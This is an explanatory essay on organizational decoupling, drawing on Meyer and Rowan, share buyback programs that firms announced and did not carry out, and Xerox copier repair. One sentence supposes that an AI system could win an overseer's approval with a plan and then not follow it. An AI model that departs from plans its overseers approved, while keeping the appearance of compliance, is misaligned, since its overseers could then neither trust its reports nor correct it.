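# How formal procedures come apart from actual work in organizations, and what this suggests about AI systems given approved plans

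## What decoupling means and why organizations do it

In the sociology of organizations, decoupling is a lasting gap between a formal procedure, policy or plan and what people actually do. The smoking ban at the United Nations is a small example. According to Allegra Laboratory's *Smoking Discouraged*, the ban remains in place even though many smokers ignore it and enforcement is patchy. A woman there, whom the essay calls Lara, admitted that violations often go unchallenged and remarked that people from all over the world naturally bring different norms.

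Organizations often keep rules they do not enforce, even though managers could repeal the rules or start enforcing them. Sociologists have mostly explained this by looking at who outside the organization expects the rules to exist.

The explanation is roughly that people keep a formal procedure because it gives their organization legitimacy, but depart from it to get the work done. A formal procedure is a written, officially approved account of how to do a piece of work, such as a manual, a checklist or a safety rule. An organization has legitimacy when those whose support it needs, including courts, funders, regulators, customers and its own staff, accept it as proper.

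### Meyer and Rowan's argument

The classic statement of decoupling is *Institutionalized Organizations*, by the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977). An organization's formal structure is its offices, departments and programs, along with the goals and policies that link them. *Institutionalized Organizations* argues against the view, which goes back to Max Weber, that formal structure spread through modern societies because it is the most effective way to coordinate complicated work. That view assumes that organizations follow their formal structure in practice, but field researchers had reported for decades that staff often broke rules, decisions went unimplemented, and inspection systems were too vague to coordinate much. If formal structure often fails to coordinate work, then coordination can't fully explain why there is so much of it.

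Meyer and Rowan instead start outside the organization, with modern societies' ready-made ideas about what a competent organization contains, such as a personnel department, a research unit or a safety program. They call these ideas "myths", though they don't mean that the ideas are false. A myth in their sense is an impersonal rule that treats some purpose as a technical one and prescribes the proper means to it. People take the rule for granted whatever its measured effect. A safety program may work very well, but managers have a reason to set one up whether or not it does.

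That reason is their Proposition 3, which holds that organizations gain legitimacy, and with it resources and a better chance of survival, by building into their formal structure the elements society regards as rational. One of their examples is No Smoking signs, which a firm needs, whether or not it enforces them, to avoid a charge of negligence and, at the extreme, closure of the building by the state. Another is economic forecasts, which help win over investors and, after a failure, let managers show that they acted prudently, even if nobody reads, understands or believes the forecasts. Some later evidence supports the proposition. In a review of the field, *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017) cite a 1998 study in which Westphal and Zajac found that the market price of corporations rose when they adopted a practice investors approved of, whether or not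 they implemented it.

Rules that an organization adopts for outside reasons can interfere with its work. Because the rules are general, they may not fit a particular task. A government-mandated curriculum may not suit a school's pupils, and a conventional treatment may make little sense for a given patient. Some rules add expense, as when a bus company must serve its required routes whether or not there are many passengers. The rules also come from different sources and conflict with one another. Meyer and Rowan observe that many parties, from governments to individual teachers, may say that they decide what a school teaches.

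They consider four ways out and find each of them only a partial solution.

- Managers can refuse the outside requirements. They then lose the resources and stability that conformity brings, and they may be unable to document the efficiency they claim in its place.
- They can conform rigidly and cut off outside dealings, but staff and outsiders soon lose patience with an organization that cannot manage ordinary exchanges.
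- They can admit, cynically, that the structure does not fit the work. This sabotages the legitimacy for which they adopted the structure.
- They can promise reform. By placing the valid structure in the future, however, they concede that the present one is not valid.

The remaining option is to keep both the structure and the working practice, but separate them. According to Proposition 4, attempts to control and coordinate activity in organizations of this type lead to conflict and loss of legitimacy, so these organizations decouple the elements of structure from activities and from each other.

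Meyer and Rowan explain decoupling largely by what inspection can and cannot fix. In a factory built around efficiency, managers inspect closely because they can correct the faults they find. Where the rules do not fit the work, closer inspection cannot make them fit and "merely makes public a record of inefficiency and inconsistency", so managers have a reason to avoid it. They do this in several ways. They delegate work to professionals and leave them to it. They state goals vaguely or replace results with categories, so that hospitals aim to treat patients rather than cure them, and schools to produce students rather than learning. They also play down performance data and let inspection become a ceremony. Staff coordinate the work among themselves, often against the rules, and so come to value colleagues' ability to get along with other people.

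Meyer and Rowan argue that decoupled organizations can avoid chaos because people assume good faith, trusting that others are doing their jobs properly and overlooking anomalies. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government departments also tend to accept credentials and vague goals at face value. Proposition 5 is that the more an organization's structure derives from myths, the more elaborately it displays confidence, satisfaction and good faith, both internally and externally. These displays have practical effects, because people who publicly commit themselves to the official picture also commit themselves to making things work in practice. A decoupled organization may therefore do its job quite well, though Meyer and Rowan decline to say whether such organizations are, on balance, good or bad for society.

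They expect decoupling to be most likely where output is hard to appraise, as in schools, research units and government bureaucracies, and least likely where buyers can examine the product. Customers and governments can inspect each automobile and legally discredit a bad one, which is much harder to do with a high school graduate. The way an organization's output is judged can also change over time. They say American schools once gave fairly specific training that people judged by strict criteria of efficiency, and only later came to provide loosely defined services that people judge by certification.

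Some evidence goes against this prediction. Brandtner (2021) compared nonprofit organizations' answers to a survey about their management practices with some five million words from their websites. Evaluation did restrain embellishment, consistent with the argument about inspection. But symbolic displays of good management were particularly common among organizations with tangible missions, which is roughly the opposite of what Meyer and Rowan's argument implies. This result is not decisive, because a tangible mission is not quite the same as an easily appraised output, and a website is not a formal procedure. Still, it suggests that "hard to appraise" is a rule of thumb with exceptions. Brandtner also found that ratings led organizations to understate management practices they really had.

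### Mock bureaucracy and loose coupling

Researchers had observed that rules and work diverge before the theory existed. In the late 1940s the sociologist Alvin Gouldner led a team that studied a gypsum mine and the factory attached to it. The resulting book, *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* (Gouldner, 1954), remains a standard source on how factory rules take hold or fail to. Gouldner distinguished three patterns by who enforces a rule and who obeys it. In the "representative" pattern, managers enforce the rule and workers obey it. In the "punishment-centered" pattern, managers try to enforce it and workers resist. In "mock bureaucracy", managers do not enforce the rule and workers do not obey it, and the usual example is a no-smoking rule. The category alone does not explain why anybody would keep such a rule, but Meyer and Rowan's remarks about negligence and No Smoking signs supply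 a reason.

They also drew on the idea of loose coupling, which the social psychologist Karl Weick and others developed in the 1970s, largely with American public schools in mind. Weick and his colleagues held that the parts of an organization often have only weak effects on one another, whereas systems theorists of the time pictured the parts as densely connected. Loose coupling is a broader idea than decoupling, and Boxenbaum and Jonsson complain that some researchers have come close to confusing them. Two departments that seldom confer are loosely coupled, but they are decoupled only if the organization maintains an official procedure requiring them to confer while they go on as before.

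### Two kinds of gap

For thirty-five years most researchers took decoupling to mean a gap between policy and practice. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that this usage had hidden a more common and more consequential gap, between practices and their intended results. They pointed out that growing demands for accountability and transparency had increased the pressure on organizations to do what their policies require. Under that pressure, an organization may carry out a policy in full and still achieve little of what the policy was for.

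Policy–practice decoupling occurs when an organization adopts a procedure but does not carry it out. Boxenbaum and Jonsson recount a radical reform of Swedish Rail, studied by Brunsson and Olsen in the early 1990s, that was formally adopted but had no significant effect on daily operations. Management had expected near chaos and was surprised that the trains and their supervisors carried on almost undisturbed. The operating departments had cooperated more willingly because the reform left their work alone. Corporate boards also decouple policy from practice when they announce share buybacks and do not make them.

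In means–ends decoupling, people do carry out the procedure, but it does little for the goal it was adopted to serve. Bromley and Powell give the example of a university that is under pressure to show the quality of its teaching and research, so it sets up a monitoring system and operates it in full. Its practice then matches its policy, but if the system measures quality poorly, the practice does little for its purpose. *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong, 2022) describes a typical sequence in which closer monitoring forces organizations to implement policies they had adopted for show, and the resulting practices then fall short of their purpose. The paper cites a British police service that introduced part-time working and saw only a marginal rise in part-time posts.

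Bromley and Powell argue that monitoring activities whose results are unclear makes internal structures more complex, keeps the organization in constant reform, and diverts resources from its core goals. In a 2014 paper on sustainability standards, Frank Wijen argued that closing the gap between rules and practice can widen the gap between practice and goals, because the rigid rules that secure compliance also remove the flexibility people need to reach the goal.

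Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, object that the label "decoupling" now covers two different problems. They argue that policy–practice decoupling concerns how observers grant or withdraw legitimacy, whereas a gap between means and ends results from ineffective methods and calls for technical remedies such as better design or cost–benefit analysis. They add that ends are not fixed in advance, since people often discover their goals by seeing what means they have.

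The first half of this objection is strong. Jabbouri and colleagues count as means–ends decoupling a research consortium whose partners committed substantial resources and missed their goal, and it is hard to see why that isn't just a failed project. In retelling the university example, Boxenbaum and Jonsson set a stricter condition, that the university must know its system is a poor means. A weaker condition would also work, that the procedure continues for years while achieving little. With a restriction like these, the distinction is worth keeping, if only because the two gaps require different evidence. One has to watch the work to find policy–practice decoupling, but watching the work will not reveal means–ends decoupling, which requires measuring the results.

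### Rule-breaking and fraud

A nurse who skips a step because she is tired has broken a rule, but we can't conclude anything about her hospital from that. If most nurses on most wards skip the step, their supervisors know or avoid finding out, and new staff learn to skip it within a month, then the gap between procedure and work belongs to the organization and will survive the replacement of any individual. Catino (2026) argues that violations are inevitable where formal rules diverge from the performance that operators have to deliver, and rejects the usual explanation that violations come from defects of character. If Catino is right, some of what managers punish as individual misconduct is an instance of decoupling, and punishing the individual will leave its cause in place.

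Fraud requires an intent to deceive. Meyer and Rowan insist that the good faith they describe is "in no way fraudulent", and there is evidence that decoupling can arise without a plan. In *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) studied 17 multinational corporations through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where local units responded without coordination across the firm, decoupling could be intentional or could simply emerge. Boxenbaum and Jonsson read Meyer and Rowan as defining decoupling as deliberate, but note that an organization may decouple an accepted practice without intending to. It seems better to leave intention out of the definition and judge it case by case.

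Still, decoupling can easily become deception. Once an organization that relies on trust knows that its practices differ from its stated procedures, it has something to hide. Boxenbaum and Jonsson cite research by Briscoe and Murphy in which organizations actively concealed the difference between what they professed and what they did. They also describe a firm, studied by MacLean and Behnam, whose compliance program did not affect its actual sales practices. Unsound selling spread until it could not be contained, and the firm lost the outside trust that the program had helped to secure. A reasonable place to draw the line is where someone assures an outsider that a procedure is operating while knowing that it is not.

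### What would count against the theory

The main objection to this theory is that it can explain anything after the fact. If staff follow a rule, the institutional theorist can say that the rule has taken hold, and if they ignore it, that the organization keeps the rule for legitimacy but has decoupled it from the work. Unless the theorist can say beforehand which to expect, no observation could count against the theory. Boxenbaum and Jonsson have a related worry that institutionalism more broadly may become a "catch-all phrase" for assorted theories of organization.

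Tolbert and Zucker (1994), in *Institutional Analyses of Organizations*, find the difficulty in the original argument. An institutionalized structure is by definition one that people take for granted as effective and necessary, which is why it produces stable behavior. Yet the argument also holds that people are apt not to act on such structures, and it is unclear how both can be true. One can reply that regulators may take a procedure for granted while staff do not, but this works only as long as the regulators do not know that staff are not following it. At the United Nations, violations of the smoking ban are common knowledge. Haack and Schoeneborn repeat a later question of Tolbert and Zucker's, whether a structure can keep its symbolic power once people widely know that it has next to no effect.

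The theory does make testable predictions, however, and Meyer and Rowan proposed tests for some of them. For example, researchers could show bankers loan applications that differ only in whether they include econometric projections. If the bankers lent no more to the firms with projections, that would be evidence against Proposition 3.

The theory also predicts that organizations that adopt a practice under outside pressure should carry it out less often than those that adopt it because they need it. Westphal and Zajac reported in 1997 that firms that were late to adopt long-term pay plans for chief executives, presumably under pressure, were less likely to implement them. But Kennedy and Fiss later found that early and late adopters alike hoped for both efficiency and legitimacy, so late adoption is an uncertain sign of motive.

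Two further kinds of evidence would weaken the legitimacy explanation. If gaps were just as wide in procedures that no outsider ever sees, legitimacy would not explain them, and one would look instead for procedures that were badly written or that staff lacked the time to follow. An organization's history may also explain a gap without any appeal to appearances. Boxenbaum and Jonsson mention a study of Copenhagen Business School, which over the years had absorbed five different models of what such a school should be and had never fully discarded the old ones. An observer who arrived late might easily mistake the leftovers for pretence. To call a gap decoupling in Meyer and Rowan's sense, therefore, one needs to show who outside the work wanted the procedure, what the organization gained by having it, and why following it would have interfered with the work.

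The same question arises when an overseer approves an AI system's plan in advance, because the overseer may accept the system on the basis of that plan whether or not the system later follows it.

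## Share buyback programs announced and not carried out

A share buyback program is a company's plan to buy back its own shares from investors. Corporate staff draft the plan, the board of directors approves it, and the company releases parts of it to the press. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) reports that the plan typically gives the reasons for buying, the number of shares authorized and the source of the money. It sets no deadline for the purchases, so a company can announce a program and then buy only a small fraction of the shares, or none.

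Researchers can measure the gap between policy and practice in a buyback program without watching anybody work, by dividing the number of shares the company bought by the number its board authorized. The case is narrow, though, because a buyback plan commits money and does not describe how to do a job.

Announcing buybacks without carrying them out also fits Meyer and Rowan's account of why organizations decouple. In the 1980s institutional investors and other shareholders wanted evidence that managers were accountable to them. A buyback announcement suggested that managers thought the shares were undervalued, and that they would give spare cash to shareholders instead of spending it on acquisitions and perks. Share prices usually rose on the news. But managers would lose control of the cash if they carried out the plan.

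### Which firms carried out their programs

In studies published in 1994 and 1998, Westphal and Zajac had already found something similar in executive pay. Many firms had adopted long-term incentive plans, which were supposed to align top managers' pay with shareholders' interests, but firms granted no shares under 54 percent of these plans. In the 2001 study, they examined which firms would announce buybacks without carrying them out.

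The study covered 412 large and medium-sized US firms from the 1985 Forbes and Fortune 500 lists, from 1985 to 1991, when buybacks were spreading quickly. The firms adopted 544 programs between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. Westphal and Zajac tracked purchases for five years after each adoption.

Westphal and Zajac measured implementation as the number of shares a firm bought in a year, divided by the number available for purchase under the plan that year. If a board authorizes 10 million shares and the company buys 900,000 in the first year, implementation is 0.09, which is also the average across all the program-years in the study. If the company buys nothing in the second year, implementation falls to zero. They scored a firm's past record by the fraction of authorized shares it never bought. A company that ended up buying 4 million of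 the 10 million shares would have a decoupling score of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

An average of 9 percent a year is roughly 40 percent over five years. *The Effect of Mandatory Disclosure on Open-Market Stock Repurchases* (Simkovic, 2009) reports a much higher estimate from Stephens and Weisbach, who found that programs from 1981 to 1990 were on average 62.6 percent complete after about 20 months. The samples differ, and US firms did not have to report their purchases then, so Westphal and Zajac's database may have missed some. Their figures are more reliable for comparing firms than for judging how much firms bought overall.

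Their first hypothesis was that firms would buy back less stock when the CEO had more power over the board. They combined four measures of that power into an index: how long the CEO had served compared with the directors, the portion of the board appointed after the CEO, whether the CEO also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned (more stock meant a weaker CEO).

The remaining hypotheses were about learning. Westphal and Zajac expected a firm to buy back less stock if it had previously adopted a buyback or incentive plan without carrying it out, or if it had board ties to firms that had done so. They expected these effects to be stronger under a powerful CEO, who would be freer to act on what the firm had learned. Some board ties were direct, through a shared director, and others were indirect, through the board of a financial institution to which both firms had ties.

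A firm's decoupling score was the proportion of authorized shares not bought back, averaged over the other firms it had ties to. If three connected firms had bought back 100, 40 and 10 percent, the score would be (0 + 0.6 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.5.

Only firms that adopt a buyback program can fail to carry it out, and adopters may be unusual, which could bias the results. Westphal and Zajac used a Heckman selection model to address this. Its first equation uses all 2,652 firm-years in the sample to estimate how likely each firm was to adopt a program in a given year. The second predicts how much stock the adopters bought back each year, with a correction based on the first. The researchers also controlled for cash flow, liquidity, debt, size, share performance, ownership and industry.

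The table gives the coefficients from their main model. The last column multiplies each coefficient by its predictor's standard deviation to show the effect of a typical difference between firms.

| Predictor | Coefficient | Effect on yearly purchases (percentage points of the program) |
|---|---|---|
| CEO power over the board | −0.004 | −0.4 |
| Buyback decoupling at directly tied firms | −0.020 | −0.6 |
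| Buyback decoupling at firms tied through a financial institution | −0.016 | −0.5 |
| Incentive-plan decoupling at directly tied firms | −0.018 | −0.6 |
| The firm's own earlier incentive-plan decoupling | −0.010 | −0.4 |
| The firm's own earlier buyback decoupling | −0.008 | −0.3 |

All of these were in the predicted direction. The last was the weakest and was statistically significant in only one of four versions of the model. Incentive-plan decoupling at indirectly tied firms had no clear effect.

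The effects are small, even compared with an average of 9 points a year, but larger in combination. Under a CEO of average power, a firm bought back about 2.2 points a year less if the firms it was directly tied to had bought back nothing than if they had bought back everything. Under a CEO one standard deviation more powerful, the difference was about 3.5 points.

Westphal and Zajac say that internal politics strongly predicts decoupling, which seems to overstate the effect of CEO power alone. But the simple correlation between CEO power and implementation is −0.22, which would imply an effect of about 3 points instead of 0.4. So the study gives better evidence for the effect's direction than for its size, which depends heavily on how one models the data.

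### Why investors did not see through it

Westphal and Zajac give three reasons why investors might keep rewarding buyback announcements even though few or no buybacks often followed. The first is their 1998 finding that share prices rose on adoption alone and that the gains could last.

Second, investors have to guess what other investors will do. An investor who suspects that a firm won't carry out its program may still buy the shares, expecting the announcement to raise the price as earlier ones did. Third, finance researchers of the period wrote a good deal about why buybacks were good news but did not consider that firms might not carry them out, so investors had little prompting to check.

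Outsiders also had difficulty checking whether a company had carried out its program. Companies usually buy through a broker, anonymously and over a long period, and before 2004 they did not have to disclose what they had bought. Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling where output is hard to appraise. A company could easily count the shares it had bought, but outsiders did not have that information.

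In Westphal and Zajac's main model, firms with more institutional ownership carried out less of their buyback programs. The researchers suggest that large shareholders find it hard to sell their shares and like formal signs of good governance, which may make them easier to satisfy with symbolic actions.

However, Bonaimé (2012), in *Repurchases, Reputation, and Returns*, found that firms that had completed more of their past programs had better share-price returns when they announced new ones. Westphal and Zajac found no sign that the market valued buybacks less as evidence accumulated that firms were not carrying them out. Both findings can be true if investors discount announcements from firms with poor records but not buybacks in general.

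### An authorization is not a promise

A finance director might reply that none of this is decoupling, because a board that authorizes purchases has not promised to make them. Legally, this is right. Simkovic explains that a firm announcing an open-market program only gives itself the option to buy, and firms generally say that their purchases will depend on market conditions. A board that stops buying when the price gets too high is therefore using the plan as written, and it can have good reason to stop. If the company pays more for its shares than they are worth, the shareholders who sell gain at the expense of those who stay.

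Some managers describe their programs this way. For *Stock Repurchases And False Signals*, Baker, Veit and Powell surveyed financial executives in early 2000 and received 218 usable responses. Of those who answered the question, 28.7 percent said that since 1995 their firm had bought fewer shares than it announced. The most common explanation was that the program was still running, and the second most common was that the share price had risen. Others said the firm had needed the money elsewhere or had always meant the announced figure as a maximum.

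That last explanation would be more convincing if firms had told investors that the figure was a maximum. Baker and colleagues checked a sample of newspaper announcements by the participating companies and found that fewer than 5 percent described it that way. More than a third of the managers who answered also said that firms frequently announce more shares than they intend to buy. Most (77.6 percent) agreed that this sends a false signal, though they were unsure whether it was legal. A lawyer at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, told the researchers that it was fraudulent.

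An announcement might raise a firm's share price even if the firm buys no shares. SMU Cox's *Why Do Some Firms Announce Stock Buybacks But Not Follow Through?* describes research by Bhattacharya and Jacobsen on 7,602 firms that announced programs between 1985 and 2012, 24 percent of which bought nothing in the fiscal year of the announcement. Bhattacharya and Jacobsen argue that a neglected, undervalued firm can use an announcement to attract speculators, who discover that the shares are cheap and bid up the price. An overvalued firm would gain nothing from the same scrutiny, and on their account, investors who responded to the announcement were not fooled. In support, they found that the firms that did not buy tended to have less investor attention, slower-moving prices, and larger price rises on the announcement.

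Low completion rates alone therefore don't show decoupling, because boards with good judgment would also leave many programs unfinished. But the option objection explains the differences between firms less well. If boards were simply exercising an option well, it is not obvious why they would buy back less stock when the CEO had appointed more of the directors. It is even less clear why an unimplemented pay plan at another company would matter, since it contains no information about whether a firm's own shares are cheap.

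Even these results do not establish that directors learned decoupling from one another, because lax directors may simply end up on the same boards. But in that case the quality of oversight would still matter, so the share price would not be the whole explanation. Westphal and Zajac also partly addressed the share-price objection by controlling for the previous year's share returns, which had almost no relation to purchases. That control would not capture a price rise during the year itself.

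*Informed Trading and False Signaling with Open Market Repurchases* (Fried, 2005) argues that managers announce buyback programs they do not intend to carry out so that they can sell their own shares at a higher price. A later study by Chan, Ikenberry, Lee and Wang suggests that such cases are uncommon. It examined more than 7,600 programs from 1980 to 2000 and found that financially distressed firms were less likely to follow through, according to the University of Illinois' *Study: Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises*. The firms suspected of misleading investors had used aggressive accounting to raise their reported earnings, but their share prices kept falling.

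A firm waiting for cheap shares should not behave like this, because a falling price ought to make buying more attractive. But one of Ikenberry's warning signs is strong earnings with weak cash flow, and a firm without cash can't buy shares even if it announced the program sincerely. Ikenberry calls the evidence circumstantial and says the vast majority of programs are well intentioned.

### What disclosure changed

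A new SEC rule took effect in December 2003. It required companies to state in their quarterly reports how many shares they had bought each month, the average price, and how many they could still buy under the program, but it did not require them to buy any.

Simkovic tracked 365 programs announced in 2004, the first year of the new rule. After 20 months they were on average 80.3 percent complete, compared with the 62.6 percent Stephens and Weisbach found for the 1980s. The proportion of programs that firms completed in full rose from 41 to 60 percent. The proportion in which firms had bought 1 percent or less of the target fell from about 11 percent to about 2.5 percent.

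Simkovic concludes that disclosure works, but his comparison has several weaknesses, some of which he discusses. More than a decade separates the two groups of programs, and much else could have changed in that time. The earlier figures are also estimates based on the fall in shares outstanding. If a company bought a million shares and issued 400,000 to employees in the same month, the estimate would count only 600,000 shares as bought, so the earlier completion rates are probably too low.

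Simkovic answers these worries with a 2004 working paper by Bhattacharya and Dittmar on programs from 1985 to 1995. Although their method tended to overstate purchases, they found that 18 percent of firms bought back no shares within four years, and that another 9 percent disappeared from the data without having bought any. They also found that completion rates fell over time, so a gradual upward trend is unlikely to explain the later rise. This is good evidence that the earlier gap was real, though about nine years separate their last programs from Simkovic's.

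Simkovic dropped 91 programs because the company's reports were unavailable or lacked the required disclosures, and firms that had bought nothing may well have been overrepresented among them. If no shares were bought under any of the 91, average completion would have been about 64 percent, hardly above the earlier figure. That assumption is extreme, but it shows how much the result depends on the missing data.

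Later work makes it more likely that something changed. SMU Cox reports that a larger share of announcing firms followed through in 2004–2012 than in earlier years. Bonaimé (2015), in *Mandatory Disclosure and Firm Behavior*, also found that completion rose significantly after the rule, but that firms announced significantly fewer and slightly smaller programs.

This matters because a completion rate can rise without firms buying more shares. A firm that authorizes 10 million shares and buys 6 million has completed 60 percent of its program. If it authorizes 7.5 million next time and again buys 6 million, completion rises to 80 percent. Average completion also rises if firms that never meant to buy stop announcing programs. So part of the improvement seems to have come from firms announcing programs closer to what they already intended to do. Investors still benefit because they can trust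 announcements more, but they do not necessarily receive more cash.

It isn't clear how the rule had its effect. Simkovic compares the rule to making poker players show their cards after each hand. Players can still bluff, but the others will remember. Bonaimé's finding about past completion and share prices fits this explanation, since a public record of purchases would make a firm's reputation easier to judge. If the explanation is right, monitoring can narrow the gap between what a firm announces and what it does without any penalty, as long as the same outsiders will deal with the firm again and care about its record.

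Monitoring whether a firm completes a buyback doesn't show whether the buyback was a good idea. A firm worried about its completion record might keep buying after its shares had become too expensive, which would harm the remaining shareholders. Some evidence suggests, though, that disclosure also restrains bad purchases. *Mandatory disclosures and opportunism* (2025) uses a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases on either side of a cutoff, and finds that disclosure can significantly reduce firms' use of buybacks to manage their reported earnings.

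In May 2023, the SEC tried to require more disclosure. It considered monthly totals too coarse, according to Jenner & Block's *SEC Adopts Amendments Requiring Additional Disclosures about an Issuer's Share Repurchases*. Vinson & Elkins' *The Wait is Over* (2023) explains that the new rules also required companies to disclose the objective and rationale of their programs, and any policies on trading by officers and directors while a program was running. ABA Banking Journal reported that the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, then ruled that the SEC had to fix the rule.

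In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies report every six months instead of every quarter. Paul, Weiss' *SEC Proposes Semiannual Reporting Option* (2026) notes that the half-yearly form would require the same disclosures as the quarterly one. Companies that chose it would therefore publish their buyback figures half as often. If the SEC adopts the proposal, researchers could compare buyback completion at these companies and at those that keep reporting quarterly, but they would have to account for the possibility that companies with poor completion records prefer to report less often.

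## Photocopier repair: the manual and the technicians

Xerox's technicians in the 1980s often departed from the repair manual, mainly because its writers could not foresee many of the faults that technicians met. On Meyer and Rowan's account, decoupling should be unlikely in this work, because customers can judge a repair by looking at a copy. The manual also had almost no outside audience to please, whereas companies announce share buybacks partly because investors like to hear about them. Customers wanted a working copier and didn't care how the technician used the manual.

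Most of the evidence comes from the anthropologist Julian Orr. Xerox hired him in 1979 to provide technical support at its Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), and by 1984 he was studying the company's service technicians, according to Stewart Brand's chapter in Books in Progress. He published his findings in the 1996 book *Talking About Machines*. Geiger (2008) notes in *Talking About Machines by Julian Orr* that Orr set out to describe the work solely from the workers' perspective.

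### What the manual covered

Xerox gave its technicians "directive documentation", a stepwise guide to diagnosis and repair. It worked as a decision tree in which each test result determined the next test until the technician reached a repair. Such a tree works only if its writers have listed the possible faults beforehand. Orr (2000), in *Lessons from Frankenstein on Technology and Society*, describes the company's view of the job as "the directed rote repair of identical broken machines".

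Orr found that each machine had its own history and users, which affected how it failed. He suggests that engineers know how a machine should behave and how it is statistically likely to fail, while technicians know how machines actually behave. In *Reproducing Knowledge*, Cox (2007) compares published accounts of the Xerox technicians and quotes Orr's description of the manual as just a "useful resource".

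Other researchers at PARC, including Orr, tried to improve such manuals in a project for the US Army. In *Semantics of Procedures*, Moran, Russell and colleagues (1988) describe how they put the directive documentation on a computer and tried to add the reasons behind each step. They concluded that the reasons are hard to add afterwards, because explanations attached to single steps lose the larger principles behind the procedure's design. Even when they showed technicians the procedure's goals and where they were in it, the structure left too little room for the unpredictable course of real troubleshooting.

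They then tried giving technicians less direction. A simplified guide to one copier, the 3300, organized its parts, symptoms and tests by function, so that experienced technicians could choose their own order. They also built a prototype that drew repair steps from the engineers' design documents, including analyses of how the machine could fail. The prototype kept the reason for each step alongside it and suggested which tests to run first. It would still have missed any fault the engineers had not considered.

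In 1993 Xerox's service organization gave a small number of technicians laptops with an expert system, a program that, much like the manual, used stored rules to diagnose faults. Orr reports that it solved the problems its programmers had included, but that these were not the majority of problems in the field. It solved only one of the cases he and his acquaintances observed, though he allows that it may have done better for others.

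### A repair that the manual could not finish

Orr recounts one of the technicians' favorite stories, about a copier that suddenly began making extremely light copies.

1. The technician looked for a cause in the machine and could not find one.
2. With nothing left to try, the technician changed the toner, the dry ink that forms the image. The copies returned to normal.
3. The technician was still unhappy, because neither the problem nor the cure made sense.
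4. A user came in and mentioned that he had recently refilled the toner bottle, which users should replace instead of refilling. He showed the technician the bottle he had used.
5. The technician could now explain the fault. A copier forms its image with electric charges, and the new toner was for a model in which all the charges are reversed, so it could not work in this one.

Orr's story does not mention the manual, but a manual for the machine could have helped only with the first step. The problem came from something a user had done, not from a broken part, and the technician learned of it only because the user happened to mention it. If the technician had followed a list of machine tests to the letter and stopped there, as staff do in a work-to-rule, the copies would have stayed light.

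Another branch in the manual's decision tree, telling technicians to change the toner when copies are too light, would have ended this repair sooner. However, Orr argues that the people around the machine cause faults of this kind, and that the possibilities are limited only by those people's imaginations. Each new branch also makes the tree longer for every technician with a different fault.

Instead, technicians told one another "war stories", accounts of difficult repairs. They told the toner story to remind themselves to look beyond the machine. Stories also helped them diagnose faults. Cox quotes Orr's explanation that technicians may know many facts about a faulty machine without being able to fit them together. Recalling similar cases lets them try arranging the facts differently. Technicians can also trust a story more easily when they know the teller is competent, which matters when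 the machine's own information is unreliable.

Because users were often the main source of information, technicians also taught them what to call the parts. When a user said "collator", the technician had to be sure the user did not mean the document handler at the other end of the machine. The company's definition of repair included none of this. According to Cox, one of Xerox's first reactions to Orr's findings was to put up posters telling technicians not to waste time on war stories.

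Orr's study of technicians' stories overstates how often the manual failed, because technicians don't tell stories about the repairs in which it worked. He could not easily have avoided this bias. Cox adds that the technicians' culture looks like one of male boasting. The laptop trial is a partial check on this, because it covered problems in the field and not just the ones worth retelling, but it did not count repairs.

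Appearances did play some part at Xerox. The company advertised that one small copier could copy onto card stock. According to Orr, it could do this for about a month, until the feeder wore down and the card began to jam. A complete rebuild would have restored the feature, but the company didn't give technicians the time or parts to do one as often as needed. The service budget didn't cover what the company had promised, and the technicians had to explain this to customers. This is more like announcing a stock buyback without carrying it out than like writing an incomplete manual.

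### The job as described and the job as done

In *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice*, Orr's colleagues Brown and Duguid (1991) generalize from his early papers. They distinguish "canonical practice", the work as an organization officially describes it, from "noncanonical practice", which includes the workarounds people use to get it done. They argue that managers who rely on the official description can miss what their staff actually do, and that this actual work determines whether the organization succeeds.

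If this is right, managers who see a gap between the official description of a job and how staff do it should not assume that the staff are at fault. Enforcing the description may also make the work harder, since a manager who relies on it would record a break when a technician spends lunch talking about a puzzling copier, even though the technician is working.

But Brown and Duguid also call the actual practices "usually valuable", and copier repair is an unusually favorable case for that claim because technicians learn quickly whether a repair has worked, and an unhappy customer will call again. In work where mistakes stay hidden for years, a bad workaround could survive.

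### Are people carrying out plans?

Lucy Suchman, another researcher at PARC, studied the customers' side of the same problem. Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, explains that Xerox cared about it because customers could use only three or four of a copier's functions, which competitors' machines also had. More detailed instructions tended to overwhelm people, and someone is said to have proposed a second set of instructions to explain the first.

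Xerox instead attached a computerized "expert help system" to a large copier. *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2006), the expanded edition of Suchman's book, describes expert systems as based on the idea that expertise consists of propositions about a subject and rules for using them. Suchman studied videotapes of people using the copier for the first time. She presented the work in her thesis, *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), and published it as a book in 1987.

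According to *Plans and Situated Actions*, the designers assumed that a user's purpose would be enough context for interpreting the user's actions. The program used any action the copier could detect to guess the user's plan, then interpreted later actions using that plan.

The weakness is that different intentions can produce the same detectable action. A user might lift the cover to check for a page left on the glass. If the copier can detect only that the cover is up, the program may treat this as the first step of making a copy and display the second. The user then sees an instruction for a task she has not started, and the program has no information that would reveal the mistake. Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*, a profile of Suchman, gives the example of a paper jam. The copier displays an instruction to reload all the pages in their original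 order, but the user understands that only the last page needs copying again.

Suchman traced the design to a view then common in cognitive science, that people first form a plan, which then prescribes their actions at any level of detail. She argued instead that plans derive from "situated action", action taken in particular, concrete circumstances. In her view, people use plans as resources to think ahead about their actions or explain them afterwards, but a plan does not determine what they do at each moment. *Planmessighet og hverdagsliv* (Svein, 2023), a lecture note from Oslo, opens with her comparison of a plan to a map, which helps travelers but does not control their movements.

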